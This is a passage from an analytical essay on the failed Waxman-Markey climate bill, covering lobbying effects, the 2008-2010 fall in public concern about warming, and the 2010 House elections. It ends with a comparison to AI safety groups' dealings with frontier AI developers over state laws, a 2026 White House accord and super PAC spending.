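The figures for campaign donations conflict even more. Nisbet cited data from MapLight, a group that tracks political money, in which interests supporting the House bill gave representatives $35 million over two years and opponents gave $4 million. A researcher at the Center for American Progress Action Fund, the political arm of Romm's employer, found that the data omitted 15 of the 18 opponents on Nisbet's own list, including ExxonMobil and Koch Industries. In her recount, opponents gave nearly nine times as much as supporters in the 2010 election cycle. But she compared whole industries, so she had the same difficulty as Romm in separating companies that wanted the bill from those that did not.

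### Estimating what the lobbying did

None of these totals shows whether lobbying changed the outcome. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure this in a 2019 study in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. They worked in three steps:

1. They took the bill's chances from the online betting market that Meng also used to estimate allowance prices.
2. They compared those chances with the share prices of listed companies that had lobbied on the bill. If a company's shares typically rose by half a percent when the chances rose by ten points, passage would be worth about 5 percent of the company's value. A company whose shares fell was an expected loser.
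3. They compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying, and used a game-theoretic model, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do, to estimate how far the lobbying had moved the bill's chances.

EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* shows that companies with more at stake spent more, and that the expected winners outspent the expected losers. But the expected losers' lobbying had more effect per dollar. Meng and Rode calculated that the bill would have had a 55 percent chance of becoming law without any corporate lobbying and had a 42 percent chance with it. They valued the lost 13 percentage points at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

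The study's lobbying figures have the same weakness as Nisbet's. Meng says in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill in 2009 and 2010. The study's list of top spenders, reproduced in McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, includes American Electric Power at $14.1 million. The company spent $7.3 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2009, so the study appears to count close to two years of the company's entire lobbying budget.

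Meng and Rode also assumed that companies expected to lose from the bill lobbied against it. These companies include American Electric Power, Duke Energy, Ford and Walmart, which Nisbet had listed as supporters. Fear of EPA rules may have led some of them, such as Duke, to want the bill anyway. The method requires share prices, so it leaves out Koch Industries and the trade associations that fought the bill.

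A 42 percent chance also looks high, since every published Senate count put the bill well short of 60 votes. Bettors may have been too optimistic or expected concessions that never came. It is easier to believe that opponents' lobbying was more effective than to believe the exact figure of 13 points. Opponents only had to keep 41 senators from voting to end debate, while supporters had to win at every stage.

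### What more money could have changed

Nisbet and Brulle both cite a study of 98 policy disputes by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the side with more resources did not consistently win. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage whatever they spent. The House vote fits this finding, since Waxman-Markey passed the year climate lobbying peaked. Companies lobbied hardest when a law looked likely, so high spending was partly a sign of the bill's strength.

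Roberts thought that comparing budgets for a single year missed most of the opponents' power. Fossil fuel companies had relationships with politicians that went back generations, and whole regions depended on their products. They could have spent far more in 2009 if they had needed to, so if supporters had raised another $100 million, opponents could have matched it.

Spending more on early local organizing would probably have helped supporters more than spending more on advertising or corporate lobbyists, but they would probably still have fallen short of 60 votes.

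Nobody has measured how much senators feared what opponents might spend later. In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations could spend unlimited amounts on independent election campaigns. The Chamber and two new conservative groups spent $73 million that year, ten times what three leading environmental groups spent. Most of that spending came after Reid had abandoned the bill, and little of it was specifically about climate, but a senator deciding how to vote that spring could already expect it.

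## Why public concern about global warming fell

While both sides were spending heavily on the climate bill, Americans were growing less worried about the climate. The share who said there was solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 71 percent in April 2008 to 57 percent in October 2009. Researchers have blamed the recession, Republican politicians, Fox News, a leak of scientists' emails and cold weather. These causes are hard to separate because they all came within about three years.

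### How far it fell

Pew and Gallup each tracked the change with repeated questions. Pew asked whether, "from what you've read and heard," there was "solid evidence that the average temperature on earth has been getting warmer" in recent decades. Gallup asked each March when the effects of global warming would begin, and one possible answer was that they already had. It also asked whether "what is said in the news" exaggerated the problem.

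| Percent who say | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solid evidence of warming (Pew)** | 77 | 77 | 71 | 57 | 59 |
| Republicans | 59 | 62 | 49 | 35 | 38 |
| Independents | 79 | 78 | 75 | 53 | 56 |
| Democrats | 91 | 86 | 83 | 75 | 79 |
| **Effects have already begun (Gallup)** | 58 | 59 | 61 | 53 | 50 |
| Republicans | 45 | 46 | 42 | 32 | 29 |
| Democrats | 70 | 70 | 76 | 68 | 70 |
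| **News exaggerates the problem (Gallup)** | 30 | 33 | 35 | 41 | 48 |
| Republicans | 52 | 56 | 59 | 68 | 72 |
| Democrats | 14 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 25 |

The Pew Research Center figures come from *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) and *Little Change in Opinions about Global Warming* (2010). *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (2016), by the sociologists Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, compiles Gallup's results by party.

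Republicans were the most skeptical throughout, but independents' views changed the most after April 2008. Given the size of each group in the October 2009 sample, independents account for about 8 points of the 14-point decline Pew measured, more than Republicans and Democrats combined. Some independents leaned Republican, and their views on warming were close to those of Republicans. In 2010, 43 percent of this group saw solid evidence of warming, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

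Jon Krosnick, a Stanford professor who had been polling on the subject since the 1990s, thought polls had overstated the decline. He called Pew's 2009 result "implausible," according to Washington Examiner's *Poll*. When he asked people for their "personal opinion" on whether the world had probably been warming over the past century, 84 percent said yes in 2007, 80 percent in 2008 and 74 percent in June 2010. In his New York Times op-ed *The Climate Majority* (2010), Krosnick objected that Pew had asked about evidence people had read or heard, and Gallup had asked about the news. Someone whose garden bloomed earlier every year might believe in warming without having read anything about it.

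Frank Newport of Gallup replied in *Reflections on Jon Krosnick's Global Warming Op-Ed* that eight different questions in three organizations' polls, including Krosnick's own, had all moved the same way. Newport's argument was stronger, because a badly worded question can make belief look too low but does not easily produce a sharp drop if the wording stays the same every year.

The two sides also disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Krosnick reported that 75 percent of Americans thought people were substantially responsible for warming. His full results, in Stanford University's *Global Warming Poll* (2010), show that 30 percent blamed mostly human activity and another 45 percent blamed people and nature equally. Pew did not offer "equally" as an answer, and 34 percent of its respondents that year said warming was mostly human-caused.

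### The recession

The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared states over time in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change* (2011). When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment." In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were also less likely to say that warming was happening.

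The search data show what people were paying attention to, not what they believed. Google also reports each term as a share of all searches, so more searches for jobs would lower the figure for global warming even if just as many people looked it up. The survey results don't have this problem.

Scruggs and Benegal (2012), in *Declining public concern about climate change*, looked at decades of American polls and at surveys from Europe. They found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. Europe was also in recession but had no Republican Party or Fox News, and they concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause in both places.

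GlobeScan's *Climate concern falls sharply but public remains conflicted* (2011), by contrast, reports that concern in 14 countries kept rising as the recession hit and fell sharply only later. GlobeScan tracked a different set of countries, so both findings could be right, but the recession cannot have had the same effect everywhere.

Gallup's polls are also mixed on whether the recession reduced concern. If money worries had pushed the environment out of people's minds, concern should have fallen for every environmental problem. In March 2009, global warming was the only one of eight for which it fell significantly, according to Gallup's *Increased Number Think Global Warming Is "Exaggerated"* (2009). Gallup's *In U.S., Many Environmental Issues at 20-Year-Low Concern* (2010) reported that a year later concern had fallen for all eight. The recession may explain the second year better than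 the first. Gallup's *Conservatives' Doubts About Global Warming Grow* (2010) adds that adults under 30 were no less likely than in 2008 to say that warming had begun, although young workers had the highest unemployment.

In a 2017 study, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate polling, tested more directly whether the recession explained the decline. Most polls question a new sample each time, but they used a panel that surveyed the same people in 2008 and again a few years later. Belief in warming had declined, but no more among people whose own finances or local economy had suffered than among others. They thought signals from politicians were a better explanation.

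This is strong evidence that losing a job or living in a depressed area did not turn people into skeptics, but weaker evidence that the recession as a whole had no effect. If news of the crisis made everyone a little less concerned about the climate, including people with secure jobs, comparing people who were hit hard with people who weren't would show no difference. Benegal and Scruggs have since softened their position, describing the economy in *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* as a "complementary explanation" alongside partisanship.

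### Politicians and television

Most people know little about climate science, so they may take their opinions from signals sent by politicians they trust. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. The sociologist Robert Brulle tested their influence in a 2012 study with Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010, then checked which of several possible causes rose and fell with it. They measured elite cues partly by how often Republicans in Congress voted against environmental bills and how much Democrats spoke about the climate.

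Cues from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern. Media coverage mattered too, but the amount of coverage depended largely on what politicians did and how the economy was doing. Extreme weather had no effect on the index of public concern, and new scientific information had very little.

Nine years contain only 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating the effects of unemployment and Republican opposition, since both rose steeply from 2008. Politicians also respond to their voters, so falling public concern may have caused some of the Republican opposition. Dunlap and colleagues note that political scientists still disagree about whether leaders or party activists mainly drove the parties apart.

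Skocpol dates the Republican turn to 2007, before the recession deepened and before Obama took office. Frederick Mayer of Duke University, who studied how Fox News and the other networks covered global warming from 2001 to 2010, found a change at about the same time. In February 2007 Fox began to present global warming much more often as a hoax, while the other networks continued to treat it mainly as a danger. That month an international panel of scientists called the evidence for warming "unequivocal," and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won an Academy Award. Mitt Romney, then seeking the Republican presidential nomination, turned against cap-and-trade during the primaries.

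Pew's polls support Skocpol's date for the start of the decline. Between January 2007 and April 2008, belief in warming fell by 13 points among Republicans but only 3 among Democrats and independents. Gallup, however, found a drop of 4 points among Republicans over roughly the same period, which could be due to chance. In both polls, the views of independents and Democrats changed little until later, so the events of 2007 explain the start of the decline better than its spread to other groups.

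Republicans heard mixed messages in 2008 because John McCain, their nominee, supported a cap. According to Science News' *(Political) party animals*, Dunlap and McCright suspected that a McCain victory offered the best chance of persuading skeptics, and that Republicans might "dig in their heels" if Obama won. They were right about what followed Obama's victory, but nobody can test what a McCain victory would have done. McCain's candidacy alone did not persuade Republican voters, and by March 2009 the share of them who thought warming had begun had fallen 10 points in a year.

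If cues matter, they should matter most to people who follow the subject. Dunlap and colleagues compared Gallup's polls from 2001–2008 with those from 2010–2016. Among Republicans who said they understood global warming very well, belief that it had begun fell from 41 to 25 percent. Among other Republicans, it fell only from 45 to 40 percent. But Gallup found that more conservatives were claiming to understand the issue well, so some of the drop in the first group may come from skeptics joining it. Similarly, if moderates leave the Republican Party, the remaining Republicans look more skeptical even though nobody has changed their mind. A panel avoids this by following the same individuals, whatever they call themselves.

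### The emails and the weather

In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the climate research unit of a British university. Skeptics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries later rejected the charge of fraud. Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans soon afterward and found that the affair had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. They relied partly on people's own reports of how the story had affected them, and someone who already distrusted scientists might well have blamed the emails.

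In Krosnick's poll the following June, 32 percent of Americans remembered the emails. Nine percent said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and another 9 percent said they showed the opposite. Publicity about errors in the international panel's reports seems to have done more damage. Fewer people remembered it, but 13 percent said it made the reports untrustworthy and only 4 percent drew the opposite conclusion. A later study of internet searches found that public interest was declining but that the scandals had not affected it, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*.

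Krosnick preferred the weather as an explanation. According to Inside Climate News' *Multiple Polls Reveal Overwhelming Concern about Global Warming among Americans*, he attributed the decline in his own polls to people who distrusted climate scientists and had noticed that 2008 was cooler than the years just before it. People who accept what scientists say about long-term trends have less reason to change their minds after a cool year.

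This conflicts with Brulle's finding that weather had no effect, but Brulle and his colleagues used records of extreme weather, while Krosnick asked people what they had noticed. A skeptic may be more likely to notice or remember a cold winter, so Krosnick could have cause and effect partly reversed. Other studies reviewed by Dunlap and colleagues found that weather had a small effect in one direction or the other, or none.

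### Comparing the timing

| Period | What happened | How opinion changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to April 2008 | Fox changes its coverage; unemployment rises from 4.6 to 5.0 percent | Solid evidence of warming: Republicans down 13 points, others down 3 |
| March 2008 to March 2009 | Unemployment rises from 5.1 to 8.7 percent; Obama wins | Effects have begun: Republicans down 10 points, Democrats down 8 |
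| Spring to October 2009 | The House passes the bill; protesters fill town halls | A "very serious" problem: down from 47 to 35 percent |
| November 2009 to March 2010 | The emails appear; much of the country has a cold, snowy winter | News exaggerates: up from 41 percent in March 2009 to 48 |

The emails cannot explain most of the decline. Pew had already recorded it in a poll finished in October 2009, six weeks before the emails appeared, and found almost no further change a year later.

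The third row doesn't fit well with the recession as an explanation. When Pew asked in April 2008 how serious a problem global warming was, 44 percent said "very serious." A year later, unemployment had risen from 5 percent to about 9, but the share saying "very serious" was 47 percent. That share then fell by 12 points in about five months, while Congress was fighting over the bill. However, Gallup had already found less concern in March 2009, and Pew's single reading of 47 percent may have been a little high.

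Concern probably fell for two reasons. From 2007, conservative politicians and media turned many Republicans against the issue. The recession then made the public as a whole less receptive, just as the bill gave opponents a reason for constant attacks. The panel study is the best single test, and it counts against personal hardship as a cause. But neither it nor the polls can separate the effect of the recession from that of the political fight, because both were national and happened at the same time. The later recovery in concern fits both explanations, since by 2012 unemployment was falling and the bill had failed. The share of Americans who thought people were the main cause of warming rose from 34 percent in 2010 to 42 percent in 2012, according to Pew Research Center's *More Say There Is Solid Evidence of Global Warming*.

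### Whether opinion mattered

Even at the low point, more Americans supported limits on emissions than opposed them. In October 2009, Pew found that 50 percent favored limiting carbon dioxide and making companies pay for their emissions, even if energy prices might rise, while 39 percent were opposed. When Krosnick asked whether the government should limit businesses' greenhouse gases, without mentioning prices, 76 percent said it should. In the same poll, 78 percent opposed higher taxes on electricity. People liked the idea of a limit much more than paying for it, and the bill's opponents spoke mostly about the cost.

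Only a minority of Americans considered the issue urgent, even before the decline. Pew Research Center (2008) found that 35 percent called global warming a top priority, which ranked it last among the issues in the survey. It ranked last again in January 2009, with 30 percent.

The Americans who cared most about global warming and those who followed the cap-and-trade bill most closely were different groups. About one in seven Americans told Krosnick that global warming was extremely important to them personally, and 92 percent of those asked in this group wanted limits on greenhouse gases. About one in seven also told Pew that they had heard a lot about cap-and-trade, while more than half had heard nothing. Those who had heard a lot opposed limits by 64 percent to 32. They included 28 percent of conservative Republicans but only 11 percent of liberal Democrats. Voters who knew enough about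 the bill to call a senator's office would therefore have been a poor guide to majority opinion.

Despite the national majorities for limits, support also varied by region. On the Pacific coast, where most senators' votes were already safe, people favored limits by 62 percent to 30. In the Midwest, home to several of the Democrats whose votes were in doubt, the public was split 44 to 43. Conservative Republicans, who had the most influence in Republican primaries, opposed limits by 60 percent to 29. These figures support Skocpol's view that opponents could block a bill through their influence within the Republican Party, without winning over the general public.

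The decline probably made it harder to win over undecided Democrats in states like Indiana and Missouri, but it cannot be the main reason the Senate bill failed. The Senate had already fallen well short of passing a cap in June 2008, when public concern was still close to its peak.

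## Whether the vote cost House Democrats their seats

House Democrats lost 63 seats and their majority in November 2010, and many people in Washington partly blamed the climate vote. In a Politico story that Nelson (2010) reposted, Linda Stuntz, an industry lawyer and former senior Energy Department official, said of moderate legislators, "I don't think any of these guys are ever going to touch it again." If the vote did end careers, House leaders have good reason not to hold another until the Senate has acted. Democrats had already drawn much the same lesson from an energy tax in 1993.

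### The 1993 energy tax

In February 1993 Bill Clinton proposed taxing most energy by its heat content, measured in British thermal units (Btu), mainly to reduce the deficit. *The BTU Tax Experience* (Erlandson 1994) describes how the White House exempted ethanol and eased the tax on heating oil, which encouraged every other industry to ask for relief. Manufacturers organized a coalition of more than 1,000 members against the tax. Citizens for a Sound Economy, the forerunner of both FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity, held rallies in four states. The environmental groups with the most active members decided the tax had changed too much for anyone to be excited about defending it.

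The House passed the budget bill containing the tax in May, 219 to 213, with no Republican votes. Democrats had only an 11–9 majority on the Senate Finance Committee, so David Boren of Oklahoma could block the bill alone, and he did until the committee replaced the energy tax with 4.3 cents on a gallon of gasoline. House Democrats had taken a risk for a tax that the committee dropped, and people began to say that the Senate had "BTU'd" them. Hennessey (2009), a former economic adviser to George W. Bush, recalled the phrase two months before the Waxman-Markey vote and warned that it was about to happen again.

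Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in forty years. "A lot of Democrat members got burnt on that vote," John Boehner said in 2009, as quoted in History News Network's *Climate Change Bill May Be Election Issue*. Al Gore, who had pressed for the tax as vice president, also thought it had contributed to the defeat, according to The American Spectator's *BTU Redux! Who Knew?*

The evidence that the energy tax vote cost House Democrats their seats is weak. The House never voted on the tax separately from the budget, and the same Democrats also had to defend a ban on assault weapons. Stanford University News Service reported in 1994 that the political scientists David Brady and Douglas Rivers saw signs that voters had punished Democrats for several votes, including those on guns, the budget and the North American trade agreement. Carbon Tax Center's *Some History* calls it revisionism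 to blame the energy tax for the loss of the House. But politicians did blame the tax. In 2008 Clinton said he preferred cap-and-trade because he had tried a carbon tax once and "It didn't work for me," although his tax had not been based on carbon.

### The 2010 results

The day after the 2010 election, Grist responded in *Ignoring evidence, Politico spins climate vote as electoral loser* (2010) that Democrats who opposed Waxman-Markey were more than three times as likely to lose their seats as those who supported it. The table shows that finding alongside figures from the Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, published in Government Executive's *Rolling the Dice* (2009).

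| | Democrats who voted yes | Democrats who voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 211 | 44 |
| Seats lost to Republicans in 2010 | 41 (19%) | 28 (64%) |
| From districts McCain won in 2008 | 20 (9%) | 29 (66%) |

Grist's count includes seats whose Democratic members retired, and it is probably a few too high because some races were still undecided. Leaving out the retirements makes little difference. Among members who ran again, 17 percent of those who voted yes were losing, compared with 58 percent of those who voted no, according to early NRDC figures used in Earthjustice's *Election*.

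The bottom row shows why these comparisons mislead. Two-thirds of the Democrats who voted no came from districts that had preferred McCain to Obama, and many voted no for that reason. The yes voters included Nancy Pelosi and dozens of others from cities where no Republican could win, so their survival is no evidence of how the vote affected a Democrat in rural Virginia.

Comparing members from similar districts can reverse the result. In an article quoted by the Washington Examiner, Brady, Rivers and their Stanford colleague Morris Fiorina looked only at Democrats seeking reelection in districts McCain had won. Eight of the 15 who voted against both the climate bill and health care reform kept their seats, as did three of the 16 who voted for only one of the bills. All seven who voted for both lost.

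The trade publication E&E Daily found the opposite among the Democratic seats that Cook rated most endangered on the eve of the election. In those seats, 61 percent of incumbents who had voted for the climate bill lost, compared with 79 percent of those who had voted against it, according to Daily Kos' *It's Not the Climate Bill, Stupid* (2010). But these ratings already reflected any damage the vote had done. A fairly safe member who became endangered because of the vote would join the list, and might still be stronger than the others on it. The Stanford comparison avoids this problem because it sorts districts by an election held before the vote, although it covers only 38 people.

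### Boucher, Perriello and two other Virginians

Four Virginia Democrats show how hard it is to judge from individual cases.

| Representative | District's choice in 2008 | Climate bill | Health care law | Result in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick Boucher | McCain | Yes | No | Lost |
| Tom Perriello | McCain | Yes | Yes | Lost |
| Glenn Nye | Obama | No | No | Lost |
| Gerry Connolly | Obama | Yes | Yes | Won |

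Boucher is the opponents' best example. He had served fourteen terms in a coal district and had negotiated the bill's concessions to coal. In Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cap-and-Trade Hurts Democrats* (2010), Myron Ebell called the election "a repudiation of cap-and-trade." Boucher had voted against the health care law, so that vote cannot explain his defeat. But McCain had won his district easily, and Gene Taylor of Mississippi, whose district was even more conservative, voted against both bills and lost too. (In 2009 Taylor had complained that colleagues "walked the plank on a bill that will never become law," according to Eddlem (2009), in *Cap and trade” Tax Fight Expected in Senate*.)

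Among other Democrats who voted as Boucher did on the two bills, Ike Skelton of Missouri and Harry Teague of New Mexico lost, while Heath Shuler of North Carolina and Ben Chandler of Kentucky won.

Perriello's loss is harder to interpret because he voted for both bills. His district usually elected Republicans, and he lost by about four points. He would have won if little more than two percent of voters had switched to him from his opponent. Either bill might have lost him that many votes.

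### Separating the climate vote from health care

Most Democrats voted the same way on both bills, so to separate the effects of the two votes, researchers depend heavily on the minority who voted for only one. Researchers estimate how well each Democrat should have done based on the district's past elections, then check whether those who voted for a bill did worse than expected.

A week after the election, the political scientists Eric McGhee and John Sides examined this question in The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010), using Democratic incumbents who had an opponent. *The most damaging roll call vote* (Masket 2010) reports similar work by Masket and Steven Greene on 41 Democrats from conservative districts. In *Cap-and-Trade Didn't Kill the Dems*, Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations studied 122 Democrats from districts that were not safe for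 the party. In his analysis, the climate vote hurts Democrats more in districts that lean more Republican.

McGhee, Sides, Masket and Greene then worked with Brendan Nyhan on a larger study, *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012). It combined election results with a survey of more than 28,000 voters in about 230 districts.

| Study | Share of the vote lost by supporting the climate bill | Share lost by supporting health care reform |
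|---|---|---|
| McGhee and Sides | 2.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Masket and Greene | No significant effect | 5.2 points |
| Levi | 0.5 to 4.5 points in a district that leans Republican by ten | 1.7 to 5.6 points |
| Nyhan and colleagues | No clear effect apart from health care | 4.5 to 5.8 points |

The table halves Levi's figures because he measured the margin between the two candidates, while the others measured the Democrat's share of the vote. His range for the climate vote is wide but does not reach zero. He also found that the climate vote may have helped Democrats in districts that leaned Democratic.

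McGhee and Sides likewise found that the climate vote hurt Democrats more in conservative districts. They estimated that it lost Skelton 5.7 points, though his district was the most Republican of any Democrat who voted for the bill. They warned that members who voted for these bills may also have been loyal to the party in other ways that voters disliked, in which case the model would attribute the effect of that loyalty to the bills.

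In *The effects of health care reform in 2010 and beyond*, the strongest of the four studies, Nyhan (2012) says that health care accounted for the damage he and his colleagues had earlier found from a group of controversial votes. The survey suggested that this was because voters thought Democrats who had supported health care reform were more liberal, and so further from their own views, even after the researchers allowed for the members' overall records.

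Brady, Fiorina and Wilkins (2011), in *The 2010 Elections*, added the climate and health care votes to academic forecasting models, which had predicted much smaller losses than occurred. According to Hayward (2011), in *Politics as Art and Science*, they concluded that 40 Democrats who voted for both bills might have kept their seats by voting against both. That number cannot be right as Hayward states it, since only about 30 incumbents who had voted for the climate bill lost. The analysis also changes both votes together, so it cannot show the effect of the climate vote alone.

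The political scientist Gary Jacobson described the election as a referendum on Obama, driven mainly by the economy and intensified by his opponents' hostility. On that view, a Democrat who voted against the bill could avoid only part of the damage.

### What the environmental groups claimed

Environmental groups argued that voters had hardly thought about the climate bill. When a poll asked people who had voted Republican to name their biggest concern about the Democrat, 1 percent mentioned energy or cap-and-trade, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Americans Want More Clean Energy & Climate Action, Not Less* (2010). Even when the pollsters listed six Republican arguments, only 7 percent of voters chose the "cap and trade energy tax." Californians also voted 61 percent to 39 to keep their state's climate law.

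The poll is good evidence that few people based their vote on cap-and-trade. But an attack can work even if voters don't remember it. If hearing about cap-and-trade made a voter think a representative was too liberal, the voter might tell a pollster that and not mention cap-and-trade. Nyhan and colleagues found this pattern for health care.

Some of the groups' earlier polling was much weaker. In *Polls*, the Environmental Defense Fund claimed after the House vote that supporting the bill had strengthened members such as Shuler and Baron Hill of Indiana, but Hill lost in 2010. In another poll, NRDC asked about a bill that would create "millions of new jobs" and "hold corporate polluters accountable," without mentioning cap-and-trade. Levi called NRDC's conclusions "fundamentally silly" in *Facing Reality on Climate Politics* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2010).

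Candidates behaved as if cap-and-trade mattered to voters. Republicans attacked Democrats over it even when they had voted against the bill, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *Democrats, After Opposing Climate Bill, Still Face GOP Attacks*. Joe Manchin, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in West Virginia, ran an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle, and he won his race. Gene Karpinski, president of the League of Conservation Voters, conceded in Inside Climate News' *In Elections, “D” for Democrat Brought Doom More than Energy Positions* that cap-and-trade was the most important issue "in some races".

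### How many seats

The evidence is consistent with House Democrats losing between zero and about three points for supporting cap-and-trade in a typical competitive district, and perhaps five or six in the most conservative ones. Supporting health care reform probably lost them about twice as many.

Levi's estimates imply that Democrats lost very few seats because of the climate vote. He gave Bob Etheridge of North Carolina a 60 percent chance of winning if he had voted no, Michael McMahon of New York 20 percent and Perriello 10 percent. These probabilities add up to about one seat, or two counting Boucher, whom Levi could not model because he had run unopposed in 2008. Levi also thought that four Democrats who voted no, including Jason Altmire of Pennsylvania and Jim Matheson of Utah, would probably have lost if they had voted yes.

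An earlier model by McGhee, published by Good Authority, gives a higher estimate. It weighted four votes equally: climate, health care, the stimulus and the 2008 bank rescue. If every defeated Democrat had voted against one more of the four, the party would have kept about 12 more seats. Twelve is a generous upper estimate for the climate vote, since many of the defeated Democrats had already opposed the climate bill. Even with 12 fewer seats, Republicans would have had a comfortable majority, because they won 242 and needed 218. By contrast, Nyhan and colleagues estimate that Democrats in competitive districts could have saved about 25 seats by voting against health care reform, just enough to keep the House.

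These models compare Democrats with one another, so they can't measure any harm the bill did to all of them equally. The attacks on Democrats who had voted no suggest that the bill did some harm of this kind. Nyhan also accepts that without the health care vote, Republicans might have devoted more of their advertising to the climate vote and made it more damaging. The small estimates therefore don't show that a climate vote would have done little damage if Obama had put climate first and health care had never reached the floor.

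### A vote without a law

Many House Democrats felt the Senate had worsened the political damage from their climate vote. In early 2010, during the last stage of the health care fight, Hennessey wrote that some already felt "burned" by that vote and would want the Senate to act first on health care.

House Democrats who voted for Waxman-Markey had taken the risk without getting the policy. It is less clear that they lost more votes because the bill died. Health care reform became law, and voting for it lost members more votes than voting for Waxman-Markey did. Waxman-Markey also would not have given members many results to show voters by November 2010, since the cap did not begin until 2012. If the bill had become law, Republicans could have campaigned against a law that was about to raise energy prices, which might have been a stronger attack.

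The climate bill's failure could also have hurt Democrats by discouraging their supporters. *Assessing the Effects of Votes in Congress* (2011), a blog post by the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, points out that comparing yes and no votes on health care cannot show how Democrats would have fared if that bill had failed. Nyhan and colleagues, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, say the health care bill's failure might have "demobilized some Democratic donors, interest groups and voters." The climate bill failed three months before the election, but nobody has measured whether its failure kept environmentalists from voting.

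Obama gave up on the policy the day after the election. Cap-and-trade, he told reporters, "was just one way of skinning the cat."

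## AI safety groups and frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, say they want rules. AI safety groups have to decide how closely to work with them, a choice much like the one EDF and NRDC made in 2006.

Writers on AI policy have looked to the climate movement for advice, mostly about protest. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says climate campaigning taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." Minh Nguyen, another former climate activist, warns in the same article that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who misunderstand the problem. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, argues that her movement relied too long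 on facts and fear. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* says that loopholes have left many cap-and-trade systems with little effect, and that AI safety may also have to rely on a patchwork of whatever measures can pass.

Neither Transformer nor *Notes* mentions USCAP. The comparison with USCAP below is a new one, and these writers might not accept it.

### What developers have backed

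In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that became law three weeks later. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

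OpenAI and Anthropic differed over whether federal law should override state AI rules. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed that May. OpenAI has since argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that developers need consistent tests. It also says it is working with the administration, other developers and business groups to shape a federal testing framework.

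On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nothing says when the auditors must finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks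 who will audit the auditors. (Her own firm sells such assessments.)

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further. According to The Next Web, they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that companies could easily game this measure, though he offered to collaborate. USCAP's members agreed on the principle of a cap in 2007 and then needed two years to work out the details.

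The binding rules on this list mostly require disclosure. Those that might actually delay a model are voluntary or only proposed.

### Money on both sides

Several USCAP companies endorsed a cap while paying trade associations that fought it. OpenAI is the closest match among AI developers. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) says that Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend without limit on elections. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. The parallel is imperfect because the money was Brockman's own, not the company's. Meta, which also signed the accord, set up its own super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates who favored lighter regulation.

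*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. These donations are better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, just as leaving the Chamber of Commerce was for PG&E and Exelon. But they also make a leading political network for tighter AI rules partly dependent on a company those rules would cover.

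The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went to one House race, a Democratic primary in New York City in which Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

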